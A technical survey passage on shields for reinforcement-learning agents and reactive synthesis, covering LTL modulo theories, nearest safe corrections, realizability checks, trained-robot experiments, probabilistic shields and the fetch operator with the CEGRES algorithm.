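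The term is slightly misleading, because a controller permits only one choice at each step, whichever list of reactions it uses. Pruning the list changes which choices are available but not how many the controller permits. In the last row of the table, a controller with the full list may permit only nine values, while both controllers that use the minimal list permit infinitely many. A shield that always output 10, whatever was proposed, would still satisfy the specification, though it would be more intrusive than any of these controllers.

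Rodríguez and colleagues recommend a permissive shield when the network's policy should dominate and an intrusive one when the specification should dominate, for example in a critical task. But all of these shields guarantee the specification equally, so an intrusive shield adds no safety with respect to the written rules. Better reasons to choose one are that it takes less time to build, runs slightly faster and may be easier to inspect. It might also avoid a danger that the engineers forgot to specify, but nothing in the construction makes that likely.

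They also state that building a shield is 2EXPTIME-complete because LTL synthesis dominates the running time. In the 2023 measurements, however, the translation took nearly all the time for the larger specifications.

### The nearest safe correction

When a shield rejects a proposal, the provider can usually choose among many values. For c₃ and the input 0, it can output any integer from 1 to 9. The solver returns 9 if the engineer asks for the largest value, and 1 if the engineer asks for the smallest sum x + y′. As with a controller, these preferences cannot make the output violate the specification.

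For a shield, a natural preference is to stay as close as possible to the network's proposal. Rodríguez and colleagues express this with a soft constraint:

∀z (f_c(x, z) → |y′ − y| ≤ |z − y|)

Here y is the proposal and y′ the correction, and the formula requires every permitted value z to be at least as far from y as y′ is. In their main definition, Rodríguez and colleagues print < instead of ≤. No y′ can satisfy that version, because z may be y′ itself, and no distance is smaller than itself. A solver would then ignore the soft constraint and return an arbitrary permitted value without warning. Their lemma about nearest values uses ≤ and is correct.

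They introduce this constraint because they think linear optimization cannot minimize a distance. For a single output, the standard workaround is to add a variable t, require t ≥ y′ − y and t ≥ y − y′, and have the solver minimize t. The smallest possible t is the distance between y and y′. For simple choices, the provider doesn't need a solver. With c₄, it can output 10 if the proposal is below 10, x if the proposal is above x, and the proposal itself otherwise.

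The engineer's preferences may conflict. Suppose the shield must correct a proposal to a value between 1 and 9, and the engineer wants a value that is above 5 and also close to the proposal. If the proposal is −3, the nearest permitted value is 1, but the other preference requires at least 6. The engineer then has to give the solver a weight for each preference to indicate which one matters more.

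A region shield can compare several legal choices, so it can find a closer correction than a shield that considers only one. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, the input is 0, the proposal is 11, and the only legal choices are assumed to be c₂ and, if the full list of reactions is used, c₃. The specification itself would allow 11 in both states, so the example needs a further rule that excludes c₁. The minimal list omits c₃ and leaves only c₂, which requires y ≤ 0, so the nearest correction is 0, a change of 11. With the full list, c₃ also permits the values from 1 to 9, so the nearest correction is 9, a change of 2.

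They prove that over the integers a region shield can always find a legal output as close as possible to the proposal. For each legal choice, the distances from the proposal to the permitted values are natural numbers, and every nonempty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. There are only finitely many legal choices, so the shield can find the nearest value for each and take the closest of these. The engineer can also restrict this search, for example to strategies with fewer than n states.

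The theorem covers only the current step. A small correction now, or none, can lead to larger corrections later, as the example with outputs above 5 shows.

### Nearest values in other theories

After the theorem, Rodríguez and colleagues remark that it also holds for other decidable theories, but it does not hold for all of them. Linear arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable, but as they explain elsewhere in the paper, a set of real numbers may have no member closest to a given point.

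The specification with the threshold 2, which is realizable over the reals, provides a counterexample:

- if x < 2, then next y > 1;
- if x ≥ 2, then y < x.

Suppose the last input was 0, the current input is 5 and the network proposes 0.5. The shield must output a number y with 1 < y < 5. An output of 1.1 is closer to the proposal than 1.5, and 1.01 is closer still. The distance can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 but never reach it, because 1 is not permitted. No legal choice has a nearest value, so the shield cannot find one by considering them all.

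A region shield can always find a nearest real value if the set of all permitted outputs is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary points, as y ≤ 12 does. A controller shield may have no nearest value even if the rules use only ≤ and ≥, because every choice makes some literals false, and the negation of y ≥ 10 is the strict constraint y < 10. Suppose the specification with the threshold 10 ranges over the reals, the input is 12, and the controller selects the choice with y < 10. If the network proposes 11, the controller shield has to replace it, but no permitted value is nearest to 11. A region shield in the state *free* permits every y ≤ 12, so it accepts 11.

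For the reals, Rodríguez and colleagues build the tolerance ε from the previous section into the formula:

∀z (f_c(x, z) → |y′ − y| < |z − y| + ε)

In the counterexample, with ε = 0.1, any y′ with 1 < y′ ≤ 1.1 satisfies this condition. The correction is then at most 0.1 further from the proposal than necessary. For most physical devices this makes no difference, but the engineer has to choose ε, and different solvers may return different values within the tolerance.

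They also suggest using other distances when there are several outputs or the theory has no numbers. The solver must be able to reason about the chosen distance. In linear arithmetic, it can handle the sum of the absolute differences, but Euclidean distance requires multiplication.

### Comparison with the real-valued shields of 2019

Rodríguez and colleagues measured speed on the 13 specifications that Wu and colleagues had used to test their shields for linear real arithmetic. They timed the Boolean part of each step separately from the computation of output values. The table gives averages over all 13.

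| Measurement | Wu and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean step, winning region | 0.47 µs | 0.21 µs |
| Boolean step, controller | not available | 0.17 µs |
| Output values, real numbers | 557 µs | 157 µs |
| Output values, integers | not available | 157 µs |
| Smallest or largest safe output | not reported | 165 µs |
| Output nearest to the proposal | not reported | 171 µs |

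On these figures, the new method finds output values 3.6 times as fast as the older one on average. Its Boolean step is also faster, even though it selects a correction and the older step only detects that one is needed. Asking for the nearest output adds only about 9 percent to the time. The new method also handles integers, while the older one works only over the reals.

The Boolean times are in either microseconds or tenths of a microsecond. In the conference text, the table's caption gives the unit as 0.1 µs, but the discussion gives the averages in microseconds, as the table above does. Microseconds are more likely, because the extended version uses them in both places. The difference has little practical effect, since finding output values takes much longer than the Boolean step with either unit, about 750 times as long if it is 1 µs and about 7,500 times as long if it is 0.1 µs.

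The size of the speedup is less certain. Wu and colleagues originally reported 0.16 to 0.43 milliseconds for a numerical correction, but the new table lists 0.34 to 0.71 milliseconds for their method. Rodríguez and colleagues do not explain the difference, which might come from a slower computer or from including the extrapolation step. The speedup would be considerably smaller against the original figures. The ranges for both methods also match those that Rodríguez and Sánchez published for their controller, so the table probably reuses the earlier measurements instead of timing a complete shield.

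A complete shield also has to run the partitioner, and the Boolean times are far too short to include the existing Python implementation. In the extended version's robot experiments, the partitioner alone took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than 250 times the average for finding an output value. The 13 specifications show that the method can handle real-valued rules with deadlines. But the table contains only running times, measured without a trained agent, so it doesn't show how often a shield would override an agent or how well the agent would still do its task.

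## Shields around reinforcement-learning agents in continuous spaces, 2024 to 2026

Two teams tested shields for LTL modulo theories around trained agents in 2024. The teams were not independent, since Rodríguez and Sánchez belonged to both. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured how often a shield intervenes and found a way to switch it off part of the time. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) examined whether a shield can always provide a safe action. The agents in both papers are small neural networks that move simulated robots towards a target, and the main rule is to avoid collisions.

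### Agents that passed their tests

Particle World is one of the two tasks that Corsi and colleagues used. The agent moves around a square arena, and four sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. The network outputs one number per direction, and the agent moves in the direction with the largest number, by 0.055 times that number. For example, if the largest number is 0.8, for "up", the agent moves up by 0.044. No step may be longer than the free distance in its direction, so the shield blocks this step if the upper sensor reads 0.03.

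Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents for each task and selected the five best. In Particle World, these five reached the target in 91 to 97 percent of runs, and none collided in 100 random trials. They then used Marabou, a program that either proves a network satisfies a rule on every input in a region or returns a counterexample, and found counterexamples for all five. In a further measurement, the same agents had collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 percent without a shield and zero with one.

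The shield replaced 5 to 11 percent of the agents' actions, a higher share than expected from the collision rates. This is possibly because a collision ends an unshielded run, whereas a shielded agent in front of a wall can propose the same blocked step many times.

Runs with the shield took 31 to 40 times as long as runs without it. The shield enforced 1,000 formulas, and the network had only two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The same shield would slow a larger network by a smaller factor.

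### Running the shield only where the network can fail

Since most of the proposed actions were already safe, Corsi and colleagues looked for inputs on which the network needs no supervision. Their method has five steps:

1. A program called ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions and samples inputs from each. If it finds no violation in a region, it provisionally labels the region safe. Otherwise it divides the region further or labels it unsafe.
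2. Marabou tries to prove that the network obeys the rule everywhere in each provisionally safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there are about 60,000 per network in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones.
4. A solver simplifies the formula that describes the merged regions.
5. The synthesis algorithm builds the shield. During operation, a program checks at every step whether the current input lies in an unsafe region, and calls the shield only if it does.

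Merging can add safe inputs to an unsafe region, but this only makes the shield run more often than necessary. Corsi and colleagues left the fourth step out of their timing tests because it made the check slightly slower.

In the other task, Mapless Navigation, a robot crosses an unknown arena using a lidar, a sensor that measures distances along fixed beams. The robot can drive and turn in the same step. Running times in the table are multiples of the time without a shield.

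| Agents | Steps with the shield active | Shield always on | Shield in unsafe regions only | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, five agents | 28.6–44.5% | 31.1–40.0× | 13.1–21.5× | 40.7–64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation, two agents | 53.1–61.7% | 4.4–4.8× | 3.5–3.6× | 20.5–25.1% |
| Mapless Navigation, three agents | 1.3–3.4% | 4.5–4.6× | 1.5–1.8× | 60.0–71.1% |

For the three agents in the last row, the shield hardly ever runs, but the agents still take at least 1.5 times as long as they do without a shield. Most of the remaining overhead probably comes from checking whether the input lies in an unsafe region.

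The largest savings come with a weaker guarantee. Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step for Mapless Navigation to save time, so only samples support the claim that the network is safe where the shield is off. In Particle World, Marabou's proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a 160-processor cluster, while synthesizing the shield took 2.7 seconds. Corsi and colleagues typically counted an unsafe action as a violation only if the network preferred it by a given margin. If they did so in the second step, even a region with a proof may contain inputs on which the network narrowly prefers an unsafe action.

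Unlike an ordinary shield, the method requires access to the network's weights, which Marabou needs, and engineers have to repeat the proofs whenever they retrain the network. The method also relies on the fact that the rule concerns only one step at a time. Under the specification with the threshold 10, an input can create an obligation for the next step, so the program would have to track the shield's state even while the shield was off, and Marabou would have to check the network separately for each state.

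Corsi and colleagues do not report the shielded agents' rewards or success rates, so their experiments show that the shield prevents collisions but not whether the agents still reach their targets.

### States without a safe action

Kim and colleagues define a shield as a function ζ(a, o, h), where a is the proposed action, o is the current observation and h is the shield's record of earlier steps. The shield is *proper* if the action it returns satisfies the specification φ for every observation and every record:

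for all o and h, φ(ζ(a, o, h), o, h) holds.

A program that only calls a solver at each step does not guarantee this. It substitutes the current o and h into the rules, and the solver looks for an action that satisfies them. But the solver checks one step at a time, so it may accept an action after which the rules contradict each other.

This can happen with the two kinds of rules that Kim and colleagues use for their robot. Collision rules forbid steps and turns that would hit an obstacle, and loop rules forbid repeating a recent action in the same place. To compare actions and places, the shield divides both into cells and stores the last few pairs in a queue.

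Suppose walls block every move except short backward steps, all of which fall into one cell of the action grid. The solver accepts the first such step. If the robot is then still in the same cell of the position grid, the loop rules forbid every further backward step, and the collision rules forbid every other move. The solver reports that no solution exists, and the robot has no safe action to carry out.

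Kim and colleagues counted how many of 500 test runs reached such a state:

| Length of the queue | Action grid of size 3 | Size 5 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer queue forbids more actions, and a coarser grid makes each queue entry forbid a larger set of actions. With a queue of 100 and a grid of size 30, no test run failed, but the realizability check showed that some state has no safe action.

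The check, done before deployment, treats the observation and the record as the environment's moves and the action as the system's response. If the system has a response to every such move, the solver will always find an action. Otherwise, the engineer has to change the rules, for example by shortening the queue. In the further experiments, Kim and colleagues used a configuration that had passed the check. They report it as a queue of 30 with a grid of size 13, but that combination is not in their table, so they probably reversed the two numbers.

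This condition is stricter than realizability in the original game, where dead ends outside the winning region do not matter because the system never leaves that region. A proper shield must account for every possible record, including those that no shielded robot could produce. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check may therefore reject rules that would work in practice.

### Rules that depend on history

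Kim and colleagues illustrate their treatment of such rules with an agent on a line, where an action a moves the agent from position x to x + a. The rule that the agent must never go below zero needs no memory, because x + a ≥ 0 expresses it using only current values. They instead print a formula that forbids steps below −1 if x < 1. This formula is too weak, because it still lets the agent move from 0.5 to −0.3.

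A rule against returning to a region does need a connection between steps, namely that the next x equals the present x + a. The direct way to write this uses the fetch operator and so gives up decidability. But if the rules only ask which of finitely many regions contains x, a weaker assumption is enough. For each region r,

always ((x + a) ∈ r → next (x ∈ r)).

The constraint on x + a involves only current values, and only its truth value affects the next step, so the formula stays within the fetch-free fragment. Kim and colleagues call the specifications that can be rewritten this way the *anticipation fragment*. Their theorem requires the current values to fully determine the variable's next value. The proof also requires the variable to appear only in constraints of its own, such as x < 10, and not in comparisons with other variables.

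The regions, like the cells of a manual discretization, do not record the exact position, so the rewritten assumption allows movements that the original rules out. The rewriting can make a realizable specification appear unrealizable, but not the reverse, because the environment only gains options.

The navigation shield handles history more simply. A program maintains the queue and passes it to the solver as part of h, so at each step the loop rules are ordinary constraints on the current action.

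### Results with trained agents

The robot in these experiments has 23 lidar beams, about 15 degrees apart. It first turns by an angle a¹ and then moves by a distance a⁰. If one of the relevant beams reads less than a precomputed threshold, the robot may not turn right, and similar rules cover left turns. The rule for moving forward applies to each front beam i:

lᵢ |cos θ̂ᵢ| ≤ W/2 → a⁰ + H < lᵢ |sin θ̂ᵢ|

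Here lᵢ is the reading, θ̂ᵢ is the beam's angle after the turn, W is the robot's width, and H is the distance from the lidar to the robot's front. The left side tests whether the obstacle is in the robot's path, and the right side requires the robot to stop short of it. Since the angle depends on a¹, the rule takes the sine and cosine of an output. Kim and colleagues name nonlinear real arithmetic as the theory, but it has neither function, so the solver needs an approximation or a different encoding of the turn.

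They tested two fully trained agents, two agents from an intermediate stage of training, and a fully trained agent that received no lidar data. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the collision rate in percent, averaged over 500 runs. The last column shows the results with an added preference for the safe turn nearest to the one the agent proposed.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Nearest safe turn |
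|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Fully trained B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Intermediate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Intermediate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Without lidar data | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

With only the collision rules, the first four agents stopped colliding but did not reach the target more often. Many runs that would have ended in a collision now ended in a timeout, because the robot moved back and forth in front of an obstacle. The loop rules raised success rates by two or three percentage points, which is no more than the variation between groups of runs (standard deviations of two to five points).

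The additions made a much larger difference for the agent without lidar data. Choosing the nearest safe turn was enough by itself to raise its success rate from 47 to 69 percent. This agent depends on the shield much more than the others do, so how the shield chooses its corrections matters more.

Kim and colleagues also tried constrained reinforcement learning, which penalizes collisions during training, but at least in this task it did not remove the need for a shield. The five best of 50 agents trained this way still collided in 5 to 9 percent of runs. Kim and colleagues describe the method as a marginal improvement over ordinary training, but these collision rates are higher than those of the ordinary agents in the table.

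In a second experiment, four agents had to cross an arena to opposite sides while keeping a minimum distance from each other. The shield reduced the collision rate from 35–49 percent to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66 percent to 93–97 percent. The agents had not been trained to avoid collisions, so the unshielded agents were a weak baseline. The result shows that a shield can provide all of the collision avoidance when it has complete information about positions and movements.

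### Real-time operation

In their own comparison with other methods, Kim and colleagues mark real-time operation as unsolved for their shield:

| Method | Checks actions | Returns a safe action | Proper shield | Optimizes the correction | Continuous states | Rules about history | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written conditions | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Solver alone | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
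| Alshiekh and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023) | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The row for Alshiekh and colleagues seems too harsh. Their water-tank shield enforced a history-dependent rule that each valve setting must last three seconds. A propositional shield also does most of its computation in advance.

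Kim and colleagues' shield calls a solver whenever it has to correct an action. The program first searches for the nearest safe action within a time limit. If the limit expires, it uses any safe action that an ordinary solver call returns. The published algorithm sets no time limit for this second call, so the shield does not guarantee a response by a deadline. Skolem functions could replace the solver only if they came from a generator that, unlike AEval, handles nonlinear arithmetic. Switching the shield off in safe regions, as Corsi and colleagues do, lowers the average time but does not speed up the slowest correction.

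### Corrupted sensor readings

A proper shield's guarantee holds for every observation o, including one that an attacker has designed to make the network err. If a perturbation reaches only the network, the shield still evaluates its rules with correct readings and replaces any unsafe action. In an extreme example, the agent without lidar data had no information about obstacles, but the shield did, and the collision rules reduced the agent's collision rate from 78 percent to zero.

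The shield cannot detect a perturbation to its own sensor readings. If an obstacle is 0.3 metres ahead and an attacker makes the lidar report 2 metres, a forward step of 0.5 metres satisfies the collision rule, and the robot hits the obstacle. Realizability does not prevent this, because it ensures only that some action satisfies the formula for the reported readings, not that the readings are correct.

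An engineer who can bound the error can include the bound in the rule. For example, if no reading is more than 0.1 metres too high, the shield can subtract 0.1 metres from each reading before it applies the rule. The engineer must then repeat the realizability check, because the stricter rule allows fewer actions.

Switching the shield off in safe regions creates another weakness. If the program that selects the region receives the correct reading but the network receives a perturbed one, the program may find a proof and leave the shield off, even though the proof does not cover the network's input. The network can then take an unsafe action that an ordinary shield would block. To keep the guarantee, the program and the network must receive exactly the same data.

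Sensors can also miss obstacles without an attack. Corsi and colleagues' robot has seven beams at 30-degree intervals, so neighbouring beams are about 50 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre. They state that for this task they can guarantee only that the robot follows the written rules, not that it avoids collisions. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions of the agent without lidar data to the same limitation and suggest adding beams.

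### Shields that start from a model of the dynamics

The robot in the navigation rules has no momentum. It moves the distance it chooses and then stops, so it can safely be close to a wall. A train needs hundreds of metres to stop, so its shield has to account for how it brakes.

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes the model as differential equations and proves a set of control rules safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes. Suppose a train travels at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and brake at 1, and receives a new command every second. If it accelerates for one more second, it covers 20.25 metres, reaches 20.5 metres per second and then needs about 210.1 metres to stop. The shield allows acceleration only if at least 230.4 metres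 of track are free, and brakes otherwise.

The expert need not know every quantity in advance. If the brakes are only known to provide a deceleration of at least 0.5 metres per second squared, the shield must assume a stopping distance of 400 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second. Once measurements show that they provide at least 0.8, the distance falls to 250 metres, and the shield intervenes less. Each such inference has a small probability of error, which the program subtracts from a fixed allowance, for example one in a million. The agent can learn how to use this allowance, but it may not look at the measured values when choosing which measurements to use, because it could then select only the favourable ones.

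One of the required proofs serves the same purpose as the check for a proper shield. It shows that at least one action is available in every state that satisfies the invariant, a condition that remains true as the system runs. The proof does not have to cover states outside the invariant, so it avoids the excessive caution of Kim and colleagues' check. The resulting guarantee covers continuous motion without a time limit, up to the chosen probability of failure. It depends on the expert's equations and on assumptions about the measurement noise. An expert may also have to complete some of the proofs by hand.

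If no such model is available, the agent can learn one. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) trains a neural network to predict the results of the agent's actions. At each step, the shield samples possible futures from this model. If the estimated probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps is too high, a second policy, trained to avoid violations, takes over. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only those steps. It requires an accurate learned model, and once the second policy has control, safety depends on how well that policy has learned to avoid violations.

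Probabilistic shields for finite models start from a Markov decision process with known probabilities. A common type, the δ-shield, compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available in the same state and blocks the action if the ratio is too high. Heck and colleagues show that this does not limit the total risk. In their example, the agent can take a risky action in each of two successive states, with a 10 percent chance of failure each time, and then faces an unavoidable risk of 10 percent. One risky action brings the total risk to 19 percent, which is within a limit of 20 percent, but two bring it to 27.1 percent. A δ-shield that allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk allows both, because each one raises the remaining risk only from 10 to 19 percent.

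Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that do keep the total below the limit. One of them first allows only the safest actions. After each run, it also allows actions it had blocked, provided that even the most dangerous policy then possible stays within the limit. It must wait until the run ends because updates during a run could allow unsafe policies.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* covers limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It assumes a finite grid of positions and a known list of possible successors for each action. The shield computes acceleration from three successive positions and jerk from four. In general, a limit on the k-th derivative involves k + 1 positions, of which the shield must store k. Within the finite model, the guarantee is absolute and the shield is maximally permissive.

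The stored positions multiply the number of states, so the algorithm first solves the game with only the speed limit and discards every sequence that loses it, then considers acceleration and jerk. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions, this took 24 seconds, while an algorithm that treated all limits at once exceeded the 60-second time limit. With a higher maximum speed and looser limits, both algorithms ran out of time. LTL modulo theories needs no grid, but its fetch-free fragment cannot subtract one position from the next.

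## Specifications that compare values across time, 2025 to 2026

Limits on speed and acceleration compare a quantity with its own earlier values. A simple example is the rule that a vehicle's velocity may change by at most 30 units per step. Over the integers, the fetch-free fragment cannot express this rule. A formula has finitely many literals, so they divide the infinitely many velocities into finitely many classes. Within a class, each literal has the same truth value for every velocity. Some class must contain two velocities more than 30 apart, say 20 and 500. The formula then has the same truth value for a vehicle that stays at 20 as for one that jumps from 20 to 500 and stays there, although only the first obeys the rule.

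Engineers can feed the previous value back as an input, as Kim and colleagues do with their queue of recent actions, but the synthesis algorithm then lets the environment choose that value freely.

### The fetch operator

In a 2025 paper at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, Rodríguez and colleagues presented a synthesis algorithm for the full logic. The fetch operator ◁ applies to a variable, and ◁v denotes the value that v had one step earlier. The velocity rule becomes

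always next |v − ◁v| ≤ 30

To look back two steps, the engineer adds a variable u with the rule "always next u = ◁v", where "next" skips step 0 because it has no earlier value. Then ◁u is the value of v two steps ago, so rules can also limit acceleration and jerk. An operator that looks one step ahead would add nothing, because shifting the formula by one step turns the lookahead into a fetch (◁).

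The order of moves still matters. The system can satisfy "always next y = ◁x" by repeating the last input, but it cannot satisfy "next ◁y = x", because it would have to predict the next input when choosing the present output. Winkler (2025), in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*, gives an example in which an assumption makes prediction unnecessary. A user of a cloud service has to set a limit today that exceeds tomorrow's resource use. If use rises by at most 2 units a day, any limit more than 2 units above today's use is enough.

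### Why realizability becomes undecidable

Realizability is undecidable for formulas with fetch, because they can describe the run of a computer program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever, even if programs have only two counters that hold natural numbers and instructions that add 1, subtract 1 or jump if a counter is zero. A formula can represent the current line and the two counters with three variables, and literals such as a = ◁a + 1 describe the effect of each instruction. If the system controls all three variables, it can satisfy "always follow the program and never reach the final line" exactly when the program runs forever. An algorithm that decided realizability would therefore also decide whether the program runs forever. The formula is a safety property, so the problem is undecidable even for the properties that shields mainly enforce.

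Winkler, who studies the same comparisons over finite traces, notes that restricting the literals may not help either. Over the integers, realizability is undecidable even if literals only compare variables with each other or with constants, without addition. The environment can make up for the missing addition. If the system claims to have added 1 to a counter but has added more, the environment can show this by naming an integer strictly between the old value and the new one. Over the rationals such a number always exists, so naming one doesn't show that the system added too much, and Winkler's procedure can decide specifications of this kind. It also decides the fetch-free case and specifications in which fetches link variables only to a bounded extent. In general it may not terminate.

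With fetch, a realizable specification may also have no finite-state strategy, whereas every realizable specification in the fetch-free fragment has one. Verification has a similar difficulty. In *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues discuss formulas such as "the next v is always greater than v". A trace that satisfies this formula never returns to an earlier state. A violation in an infinite-state system therefore need not be a finite path followed by a loop, the pattern many algorithms for finite systems search for.

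### An assumption about the past

Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate the role of fetch with a specification over the integers, where the environment controls x and the system controls y. Both rules stand under "always":

- if x < 0, then next (y ≥ x);
- if x ≥ 0, then y < x.

In the first rule, y and x both take their values at the next step. The environment wins by playing −1 and then 1, because after the −1 the first rule requires y ≥ 1 at the second step, while the second rule requires y < 1 there.

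Now suppose the environment must decrease x at every step (the assumption "always next x < ◁x"). Once x is negative, it stays negative, so the two requirements never apply at the same step. The system wins by playing y = x if x is negative and y = x − 1 otherwise.

An engineer might remove the fetch by replacing ◁x with a fresh variable z that the environment controls, which changes the assumption to "always next x < z". The environment can then play −1 and 1 again and set z to 2 at the second step, even though the previous input was −1. The formula doesn't require z to equal the previous input, so the specification is unrealizable again.

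The replacement can only add to the environment's options, so if the system wins the new game, it also wins the original one. A win for the environment may not carry over, because the environment may have won by misreporting the past.

### Learning from illegal moves

Rodríguez and colleagues call the algorithm CEGRES (counterexample-guided reactive synthesis). It starts with an abstraction that is too simple and corrects it whenever the winner's strategy contains an illegal move. The algorithm has two nested loops, the inner of which handles fetch-free specifications. The inner loop begins with free propositions and adds a dependency only when a strategy violates it, whereas Boolean abstraction, the 2023 method, finds the possible reactions before it solves the game.

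On the two rules without the assumption, the inner loop could proceed as follows:

1. The environment controls propositions for x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and the system controls propositions for y ≥ x and y < x. An LTL tool finds that the system wins by making both of its propositions true at every step. An SMT solver reports that no y fits, so the algorithm forbids this combination.
2. The environment now wins, for example by making x < 0 and x ≥ 0 true together. No x fits, so the algorithm forbids this combination too.
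3. The environment wins by making x < 0 true first and x ≥ 0 true afterwards. Numbers exist for both moves, so the specification is unrealizable.

Some combinations of literals are possible only for certain inputs. In the example with the threshold 10, the system can satisfy both y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x only if x ≥ 10. The algorithm derives this condition by quantifier elimination and adds it to the game. The inner loop always terminates because there are finitely many combinations.

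The outer loop handles fetch:

1. It replaces every fetched variable with a fresh variable that the environment controls.
2. The inner loop solves the resulting game. If the system wins, the original specification is realizable and the algorithm stops.
3. If the environment wins, a solver checks each pair of consecutive moves in its strategy. The second move must remain possible when the fresh variables hold the true values from the first. If every pair passes, the specification is unrealizable.
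4. If a pair fails, the algorithm computes which previous values would make the second move possible, adds a constraint on them and returns to the second step.

To state this constraint for a single fetched variable x, let E(x, z) describe the environment's second move, where z is the supposed previous value of x. The move is possible for the values of z that satisfy

A(z) = ∃x E(x, z)

The algorithm adds the assumption

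always ((next A(z)) → A(x))

Rodríguez and colleagues call this a *reactive tautology*. It holds on every trace in which z is always the previous value of x, because the next value of z is then the present value of x. Adding it therefore excludes only traces in which z differs from the previous value of x at some step.

In the example, the environment's second move requires x ≥ 0 and x < z. Such an x exists exactly when z > 0, so the new assumption is "if the next z is positive, then x is positive now". After playing −1, the environment can no longer set z above 0. Since x must be below z, the next input must be negative. The system now wins, so the verdict is "realizable".

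The paper reverses such a condition in one of its examples. The environment must always play more than 10, and the system must keep each output below the next input. The environment can win only if the previous output is at least 11, but the printed tautology concerns outputs below 11. With the printed condition, the environment would still win the abstract game.

### When the outer loop stops

For unbounded integers, the outer loop may add tautologies forever. Suppose the environment starts with x = 0 and must add 1 at every step, and the specification requires that x never equal −1. This is realizable because x never becomes negative. But in the abstract game, the environment can falsely set z, the previous value of x, to −2 and play x = −1. The algorithm then adds the tautology that the next z can be −2 only if x is −2 now. The environment responds by starting its false history at −3,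 then at −4, and so on. The fact "if x ≥ 0, then the next z ≥ 0" would rule out all these histories, but the algorithm builds its conditions from the literals in the environment's moves, which here contain only equations.

Rodríguez and colleagues compare reactive tautologies to inductive invariants, the facts a verifier needs to prove that a program never reaches an error. In their experiments, finding suitable tautologies was the hard part. When they supplied the right ones by hand, the outer loop finished in one iteration.

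The algorithm always terminates if the variables have a bounded domain, such as 16-bit or 32-bit integers, because there are only finitely many facts to learn. A later tool for shielding a language model builds on this case. One could also encode bounded numbers as propositions for an ordinary LTL tool, but the encoding soon becomes too large. Rodríguez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a water tank in which each new level must differ from the previous one by more than an amount d and stay within fixed limits. In one version the environment chooses d, and the other has no environment. Times are in seconds.

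| Size parameter | No environment, propositions | No environment, CEGRES | With environment, propositions | With environment, CEGRES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 2,738 | 1,222 | timeout | 1,926 |
| 100 | timeout | 32 | timeout | 44 |
| 1,000 | timeout | 16 | timeout | 17 |
| 100,000 | timeout | 13 | timeout | 13 |

Larger tanks were easier for CEGRES because they leave more room between the limits. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result. The tank is also an unusually easy test because the system chooses the water level itself, and the rule sets a minimum change but no maximum. The level may therefore jump from nearly empty to nearly full in one step.

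On the fetch-free industrial specifications from 2023, the inner loop was far faster than the earlier search for reactions. It took 1 second in 24 of 25 test cases and 2 seconds for the complete train specification. The earlier method failed to finish eight of the larger cases within 12 hours, but those cases merge groups of literals that the earlier method would normally process separately. The paper lists seven such groups for the train, which took the earlier method just under two hours in total.

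This speed helps with controller shields, which need only one strategy. The method doesn't directly provide a region shield, because its inner loop stops as soon as it finds a legal strategy, and other moves in the Boolean game may still represent impossible combinations of numbers. A winning region computed from that game could therefore contain states in which the real system loses.

### Languages that only allow updates

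Temporal stream logic instead handles data that persists over time with formulas that describe a program with memory cells. At each step, the program tests predicates on its cells and inputs and then updates the cells, for example with x := x + i. In *Temporal Stream Logic* (2017), the functions in these updates have no fixed meaning, so the synthesis algorithm can plan the order of operations without reasoning about the data. Synthesis is still undecidable, and the proposed algorithm refines an LTL approximation step by step. A later version, temporal stream logic modulo theories, gives functions such as addition their usual meaning.

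Maderbacher (2022) describes an abstraction-refinement method for this version. It represents each predicate and update by a proposition and passes the resulting LTL specification to an LTL tool. If that specification is realizable, so is the original. Otherwise, the method checks whether the environment's strategy depends on something impossible in the theory, such as x staying the same after x := x + 1. If it does, the method adds an assumption that excludes it and tries again. In Maderbacher's example, an input i lies between 0 and 4, and a cell x must stay between 0 and 99. The resulting program subtracts i from x if x > i, and adds i otherwise.

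Rodríguez and colleagues argue that such a language is unsuitable for post-shields. It can express x = ◁x through an update, but not x < ◁x. They say that because an update is an equation, a shield that enforced it would allow only one move.

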